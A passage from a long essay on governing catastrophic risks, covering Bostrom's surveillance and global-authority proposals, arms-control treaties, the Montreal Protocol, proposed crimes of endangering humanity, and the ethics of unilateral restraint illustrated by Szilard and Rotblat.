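Bostrom identifies two governance gaps in what he calls the semi-anarchic condition: weak control over individuals and weak coordination between states. Closing the first would require *preventive policing* that stops even people whom punishment does not deter. Closing the second would require *global governance* that makes states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to defect.

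To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software checks the recordings for signs of an attack. If something looks suspicious, an officer reviews the recording and can send the police. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of the world's income.

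Such a system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people try to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and that the software classifies 99.9 percent of people correctly. It would miss eight attackers, and one would be enough to kill everyone. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each real attacker. To keep the chance of missing anyone below 1 percent, it could miss only about one attacker in 800,000.

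Policing alone would do nothing about a "safe first strike", where the danger comes from governments. Better control at home might even make wars worse, since modern states have used that control to raise taxes and armies. To address the danger of a first strike, Bostrom proposes a global authority that would order countries to dismantle their nuclear weapons and would conduct whatever inspections were necessary. The authority might keep some nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rearm.

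If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its citizens closely. A single state that refused, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would put all the others at risk, so somebody would have to make it comply. Bostrom concludes that civilization would have a general ability to protect itself only if it had both close monitoring within states and a way to make states comply, although narrower measures, such as restricting access to certain laboratory equipment, could still reduce particular risks.

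Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait to act until a danger appeared. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, while a blogger might work out how to misuse a published discovery within days. Governments could prepare a surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off, but a future government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom admits he says little about such drawbacks and does not claim that his proposals would be worthwhile overall.

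### A ban without inspectors

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers doubted their military value, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons but provides no routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

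The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. It set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly worked on biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty didn't provide for inspections, so the Americans had no way to prove that they weren't.

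Cheating was also hard to recognize from outside. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The truth came out only after another Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992.

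Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than nuclear ones, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and a small sample can quickly grow into a large supply. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters but could expose commercial secrets and its own biodefense work.

More than half a century after the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature, its members still have no regular way to check each other's compliance. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that in 2022 they set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The group could not agree on a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and had to schedule further talks. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention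 Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the tenth session for December 7–11, 2026.

### Counting uranium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives inspectors something they can measure. Members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors seal containers, install cameras and compare the declarations with what they find. They try to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, either of which is roughly enough for one bomb.

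Inspectors can easily miss what a country never declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, partly at sites they regularly visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stronger but voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test dust and soil for traces of undeclared work.

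Detection also doesn't stop a country that is willing to accept the consequences. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite severe UN sanctions. Members can leave the treaty with three months' notice, so a government can build up its civilian nuclear industry as a member and then withdraw.

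In 2026, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members, but inspections have suffered a serious setback in Iran. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran sharply restricted inspectors' access. Later that year, the International Atomic Energy Agency said it could no longer verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it had last estimated at about 440 kilograms.

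The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine, though alliances and the cost of a weapons program also helped. But it permits five members to keep their weapons, including the two countries with by far the largest arsenals. All five promised to negotiate disarmament, but no inspector can require them to complete it.

### Sanctions that few countries had to face

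The Montreal Protocol of 1987, Barrett and Dannenberg's model for sanctions, dealt with temptation better than the other treaties. Its trade restrictions made it costly to stay out. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that they also kept manufacturers from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to members.

The treaty also offered rewards, giving developing countries more time to comply and money for new equipment. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the treaty.

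Cheating is hard to hide because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. According to a UN-backed assessment in 2022, the ozone layer is expected to recover over most of the world by about 2040 if current policies continue.

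Several years of undetected cheating can delay the ozone layer's recovery, but taking that long to discover a weapon that could destroy the other side would be far more dangerous. The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve because manufacturers found affordable substitutes and most governments expected to gain more than they spent. Some influential countries would have benefited even from acting alone. Anomaly makes a similar criticism of Barrett's comparison with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which set limits for only 38 wealthy countries. Better sanctions might have helped the protocol, but they would not have made fossil fuels as easy to replace as ozone-depleting chemicals.

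### A crime with no court left to try it

Legal scholars have proposed that international law punish people who try to destroy humanity or recklessly endanger it. The International Criminal Court can try four crimes: genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Campaigners want to add a fifth, ecocide, or severe damage to the environment, according to the Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide*. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* calls for a separate convention on omnicide, arguing that new technologies could soon allow many states and private groups to cause human extinction on their own.

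If prosecutors had to wait for an omnicide to happen, the threat of punishment would be empty. In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon therefore proposes a crime, postericide, that consists of creating the danger. Her model is drunk driving, which is illegal even if the driver gets home safely. Prosecutors would have to show that the person knowingly imposed an impermissible danger, but not that they wanted the harm.

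In one of McKinnon's examples, a company cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The world keeps burning fossil fuels, the company collapses in a financial crash, and no one replaces the particles. Temperatures then rise to catastrophic levels. Nobody wanted this, but officials or executives might have known that it could happen. McKinnon doesn't decide who would be guilty, but she exempts ordinary people whose daily activities produce greenhouse gases, so the law wouldn't apply to most small contributions.

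Such a law could deter a cautious executive more easily than a terrorist, and it would not stop the apocalyptic residual. Suppose a conviction would harm an executive ten times as much as a risky project would benefit their career. A chance of conviction above 10 percent would then be enough to stop them. The law would also give engineers and officers a legal reason to refuse dangerous orders.

The law would also need a test for which dangers count. McKinnon borrows one from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that precise probabilities matter little when the possible loss is massive, people understand how it would happen, the conditions for it are building up, and prevention would not cost too much. This test works fairly well for climate change but is much less helpful for AI, because researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. Also, an executive who sincerely thought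 the risk negligible would not be reckless. Unless the law also required companies to investigate the risks, it might encourage them to avoid research that could show their products were dangerous.

Enforcement is the most immediate obstacle, since the United States, Russia and China do not belong to the International Criminal Court. Putin attended the November summit in Shenzhen despite the court's 2023 warrant for his arrest. McKinnon also acknowledges that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment.

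Another approach places the duty on governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this argument on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. Lawyers still dispute the exact scope of that principle, and a state that accepts the duty could claim to meet it with very weak rules.

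### Whether the protector becomes the danger

The greatest objection to the institutions Bostrom proposes is that they could do more harm than the technologies they would control. No private group has killed on the scale that states have. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and Communist governments killed tens of millions within their own borders. A world government would end wars between independent states, but its citizens would have nowhere to flee and no rival power could stop it.

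A world government might develop the weapons it forbade to everyone else. In Bostrom's examples, it has automated surveillance of the entire population and perhaps a nuclear arsenal. Officials could come to see any movement that threatened their power as a threat to humanity's survival. Bostrom acknowledges that a harmful ideology could capture such a government permanently. He adds that a single superpower able to impose its will on other countries would be enough for his argument.

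People who fear both permanent tyranny and omnicide therefore face a trade-off. Suppose strong global control reduced the century's risk of a technological catastrophe from 10 percent to 2 percent. It would reduce the total risk only if it added less than 8 percentage points of new risk from tyranny, civil war or misuse of its weapons. Nobody can estimate the reduction or the added risk well.

In his 2018 reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance without looking as hard for overlooked costs. Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who had found no strong trend either and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams. Hanson also warns that governments that plan around an unlikely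 disaster may adopt rules that work badly the rest of the time.

Past data can't rule out a discovery that suddenly makes mass killing easy. But the lack of a trend in that direction is a good reason not to build a panopticon now, and Bostrom needs to show that a less intrusive system could not expand in time. Hanson recommends improving governance so that people get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

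Other critics expect freer research to protect people better than surveillance would. Cheap, effective vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered pandemic survivable without anyone watching every laboratory. Bostrom partly agrees, since he wants researchers to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. But this works only if a defense exists and arrives in time. If the first use of a weapon could kill nearly everyone, the defense would have to be ready before the weapon was used.

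### Governing without a central authority

The argument that people need a state to restrain them goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He thought that everyone prefers peace, but that nobody has enough reason to hold back without a state. The political theorist Michael Taylor sets out this argument in his *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* to criticize it.

The strongest evidence against Hobbes comes from *Governing the Commons* (1990), in which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Many had managed these resources for centuries without a central authority or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared alpine meadow than they could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it kept the herds in proportion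 to what the villagers could grow.

Ostrom found that successful communities usually had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and gave the people who had to follow the rules a say in them. Members watched each other, punished a first offense lightly and repeated offenses more severely, and had easy ways to settle disputes. In some irrigation systems, watching took almost no extra effort because farmers took turns, and the one waiting for water was already there to see whether the last one took too much.

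Countries can cooperate in a similar way. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes models in which countries join an environmental agreement voluntarily and no international body can enforce it. In these models, members cut pollution more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which hurts the country that left. Ostrom later argued that cities, companies and national governments should all act on climate change without waiting for a single global treaty.

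Ostrom's findings weaken the claim that only a world government can solve coordination problems, but they apply poorly to preventing omnicide. The villagers she studied knew each other, expected to live together for generations and could safely let a neighbor off with a small fine. A community can learn from a case of water theft, but it might not survive the release of a lethal virus. Ostrom also found that local arrangements last longer when higher authorities respect people's right to organize, and that larger systems work best when they are organized in several layers.

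Governance of this kind may be enough for dangers that build up slowly and that many people can observe. To guard against a weapon that one person could make in secret, though, people would have to watch each other so closely that it might feel much like Bostrom's panopticon, even without a central authority.

### Whether institutions replace good intentions

Institutions make strong good intentions less necessary. A government that cared nothing about the ozone layer still had reason to join the Montreal Protocol once its trading partners had joined. Some countries had to go first, but they didn't have to be especially generous, because they expected to benefit themselves.

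Running an institution also takes some willingness to sacrifice. A country that imposes sanctions loses trade, so each country would rather leave sanctions to the others. Inspectors must report what they find even when a powerful government objects, and surveillance officers must resist using what they know against their own opponents. Another institution can monitor them, but its staff will need monitoring too, so at some point the system depends on people who do their jobs honestly even when they could profit from dishonesty.

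The institutions that would matter most for preventing omnicide are probably the hardest to create, because the strongest states would have to give up the most. Those states have so far kept exemptions for themselves, such as the veto in the Security Council and the right of five countries to nuclear weapons. In the September accord on AI, the American government and the companies it covers agreed to rules that no court can enforce. The strongest states would accept inspections that could stop their most valuable programs only if they were averse enough to omnicide to risk losing those programs, or if the danger were so clear that accepting inspections was plainly in their own interest.

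## Whether one party's restraint matters if others do not follow

Until some institution can bind the strongest states, every government, company and scientist has to decide whether to hold back without knowing what the others will do. One party's restraint can make a disaster less likely even if it can't keep humanity safe by itself, so being insufficient doesn't make it pointless. But people who go ahead often claim that their restraint would not lower the risk at all, because someone else would do whatever they chose not to do.

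### "Someone else will do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defense in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research but says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Few people would accept the same defense from a hired killer, yet anyone who judges actions by their results will find it hard to answer.

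The strength of the defense depends on the chance *r* that somebody else does the work if the scientist refuses, and on the ratio *k* of the danger of that person's work to the danger of his. Refusing leaves *rk* times the original danger, so the defense holds completely only if *rk* is at least 1. In the earlier example of a developer with a 90 percent chance of being replaced by an equally dangerous one, refusing still removed a tenth of the danger. It would have made things worse only if the replacement had been more than 11 percent more dangerous. The defense also requires the other person to act in the scientist's place, as a new applicant for his job would. It therefore doesn't fit nuclear disarmament, because a country that gives up its weapons does not cause another country to acquire them in its place.

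A common reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did that. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this reply fails because a full description of the scientist's action includes the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the weapons job. If everyone in that position took the job, the result would be the same. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description can be dangerous, because a country might then conclude that it should disarm even if its rivals would destroy it.

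Glover prefers to point to side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful work that the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may make weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. But these effects aren't always enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might lose a great deal by refusing and influence nobody.

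Some people would refuse even if others did not. Glover calls their view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may rule the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks they may be keeping themselves blameless while others suffer for it. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. A visitor who refuses in order to protect his integrity puts it above nineteen lives. The principle may be a good reason not to build a terrible weapon, but it does not show that refusing makes anyone safer.

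### Parfit's answers

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on "mistakes in moral mathematics", Derek Parfit argued that people who say their actions make no difference often miscalculate. One mistake is to consider only what each person does alone. Suppose two men shoot Parfit at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither man makes him worse off, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit argued that each man still acts wrongly, because together they kill him.

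Parfit (1988) withdrew this answer four years later in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, writing, "The mistake was mine." He now held that the two men acted wrongly together, but that neither acted wrongly individually if judged only by actual results. Whether a man deserves blame depends on what he had reason to expect. A gunman who knew nothing of the other expected to kill. If the two had agreed to shoot, each man's agreement made the other's shot more likely. Parfit also saw that it is difficult to decide who belongs to the group. Excluding people whose actions had no effect requires asking what each person's own action did, which the appeal to groups was supposed to avoid.

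Even the original answer does not fit Glover's scientist well. Both gunmen shoot, but the scientist and his replacement don't both take the job. If the scientist takes it, the replacement has done nothing, so the two have not done harm together. The answer fits better when two laboratories each release the same dangerous discovery.

Parfit also answers that small chances and small effects count. If holding back requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do it too, a person should hold back, because it may help. Usually it does require a sacrifice, and then the size of the chance matters. Suppose a weapon would kill 10,000 people on average, and there is one chance in 1,000 that nobody will build it if one scientist refuses. Refusing saves ten lives on average, which is worth a considerable sacrifice.

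*Is Objective Consequentialism Self-Defeating?* (Sachs, 2004) builds on Regan's theorem about benevolent people who fail to coordinate. It describes a city threatened by a flood, where nobody knows how many volunteers it will take to hold back the river. Each resident thinks one more volunteer will almost certainly make no difference and stays home to earn money for charity, so everyone drowns.

But these residents have made the mistake Parfit warned about. Suppose the city has 100,000 people, and the number of volunteers it needs is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100,000. Each additional volunteer then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 100,000 people. That is one life on average, which is surely worth more than a night's earnings. The example is more troubling if the residents know that the city needs thousands of volunteers and that nobody else is coming. One person's sandbags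 are then useless, so even residents who count small chances correctly have no reason to start.

Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover replies that if 100 such thefts add up to a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it, so each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to 100 people, which is as bad as stealing one lunch.

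In Parfit's version, each torturer presses a button that increases many victims' pain by an imperceptible amount. Critics doubt that pain can get worse if the person feeling it can't tell. Parfit also imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button once on a day when nobody else is working. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, but Parfit concludes that he does, because his action has the same effect as any torturer's on an ordinary day. Glover leans toward the view that contributions are not wrong if they never add up to anything noticeable. Their disagreement matters little for omnicide, because a small contribution to omnicide raises the chance of death, which does not come in imperceptible amounts.

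Crediting each participant with an equal share of the total can still mislead. In an example of Regan's that Sachs discusses, 50 people could join a project that will raise $60,000 for charity but needs only 49 of them. The fiftieth could raise $1,000 alone. An equal share of the project would credit him with $1,200, but he would add nothing by joining, so he should work alone. Parfit agrees that the difference each action makes is what counts. To answer the scientist who says that he is replaceable, we therefore have to show that his refusal would change something.

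### What restraint can change

A party that gives up a dangerous capability leaves one fewer actor that might make a mistake or change its mind. In the earlier example of ten parties, this lowered the risk of omnicide over a century from about 63 to 59 percent. With 8 billion people alive, even this small reduction would save about 300 million lives on average.

Restraint can also delay dangerous work. Suppose that one laboratory refuses to do the work and a rival needs two more years to do it. The delay helps only if people use it, for example to look for a defense. If researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding one each year, they have a 19 percent chance of finding one in that time.

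A party that visibly holds back may make it safe for others to do the same. In the first assurance game, holding back was a country's best choice only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back too. A sacrifice can make the rival more confident only if the rival sees it. If it raises the rival's confidence from 60 to 70 percent, the rival's best choice changes from defecting to holding back.

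Restraint may start a norm too. Glover describes "spirals", in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. If each scientist who refuses weapons work persuades, on average, half a scientist to do the same, one refusal eventually leads to a total of two, including the first. But Glover warns that nobody can predict when a spiral will start or how far it will go. For example, the Soviet biological weapons program continued after the United States renounced such weapons.

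### When restraint helps someone less careful

The main worry about holding back alone is that a more reckless rival will take the lead. For the same reason, Glover's scientist might take the job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired, to keep out a more enthusiastic chemist. Glover thinks such people underestimate how years of pretense would change them, since deceit at work may spread to the rest of their lives. An organization that joins a race to make it safer faces a similar danger, because the organization has to keep up with its rivals to have any influence.

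Still, the worry is sometimes justified. In the earlier example, one developer's AGI had a 9 percent chance of causing ruin and its rival's had a 10 percent chance. If the rival is certain to finish, the first developer raises the risk to 10 percent by dropping out. But if the rival is only 80 percent likely to finish, dropping out lowers the risk to 8 percent.

Whether one party's restraint matters therefore depends mainly on what the rival would do if the careful party stopped, but also on how much more dangerous the rival is. A competitor is a bad judge of that danger. Outside experts could compare the two sides' precautions, and spies or inspectors might learn how far behind the rival is. A party that can't find out may do better to stop in a way it can reverse, as AI companies have done when they paused, and watch how the others respond. This won't work if a short delay would give the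 rival a permanent advantage.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1935, before the atomic bomb existed, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard was the first to think of the nuclear chain reaction, but leading British physicists thought it was unworkable and disliked the idea of secrecy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews.

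The discovery that uranium atoms could be split, a process called fission, made the danger more realistic. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more uranium. In January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi had called a chain reaction a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 percent, and that their colleague Isidor Rabi had replied that 10 percent wasn't remote if they might die of it.

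On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about the danger of publishing and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing but had asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

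At the end of March, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr was doubtful but went along.

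Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results. His team called the plan reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work. Szilard explained that the report concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot-Curie still wanted to publish. The French believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away. They doubted that results circulating among four countries would stay hidden from Germany. They also feared that others would publish first, and that they could then lose credit and funding for research on nuclear power.

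This last fear was the replaceability defense, and acting on it helped bring about the feared outcome. Other physicists were ready to wait if the French did. Once the French refused, the Columbia group published too, having delayed its papers by only a few weeks. In April, the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Weart finds that their results prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But the French were probably right that silence could not have lasted long, since German and Soviet physicists already knew about fission.

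### The graphite secret

Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. In February 1940, he withheld a paper explaining how a reactor might work, though he also used the prospect of publishing it to press the American government to support the research. That spring, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. The head of their department later asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi agreed.

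The holdouts soon accepted secrecy. In June, two physicists at Berkeley published an important step toward making plutonium without realizing its significance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, whom Szilard and Eugene Wigner had persuaded of the danger, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised that physicists would eventually get credit as of the original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The German conquest of France had made secrecy easier to accept, but Szilard's earlier efforts had also introduced the idea and won over Breit, who became one of its main advocates.

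The effect of keeping the American graphite measurement secret is uncertain. *Piles of piles* (2020) follows the usual account, in which the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded in 1941 that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then relied on heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

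Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the story of Bothe's blunder. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that the best German graphite was unsuitable. Its impurities were equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a strong neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 for the best American graphite. The Americans made theirs from an unusually pure petroleum coke, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

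This makes it less likely that secrecy about graphite kept Germany from building a reactor. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted that pure carbon would absorb few neutrons, and another German physicist found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The American figure would have confirmed that purer graphite could work, and Germany might then have tried harder to make some, but it would still have lacked the necessary coke.

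The secrecy also applied only to publication. Szilard wanted to keep Germany from getting a bomb, and he worked to make sure the United States got one first.

### Rotblat leaves the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat had kept silent about fission until war broke out, but early in 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he explained that he had wanted the bomb only to deter Germany from using one. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its attempt to build one, he resigned and returned to England.

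Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the project, which tested a bomb the following July. Many other scientists worked on it, and others could do his work. His departure also sent no signal, because he was not allowed to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement, he was kept from telling them, and security officers had a thick file accusing him of spying. Wilkie and Connor report in The Independent that the other scientists also knew by then that Germany could not have a bomb. Those scientists stayed, and Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only one to leave on moral grounds.

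The effects of Rotblat's departure came later. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Leaving the bomb project* (1985) first explained publicly why he had left, four decades after he did so. By then his refusal could serve as an example to other scientists, and nobody could accuse him of condemning a weapon he had helped finish. We can't tell how much leaving added to his influence, since several physicists who stayed at Los Alamos also became prominent advocates of arms control.

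It isn't clear that he could have done more by staying. Szilard remained on the project, and in July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.
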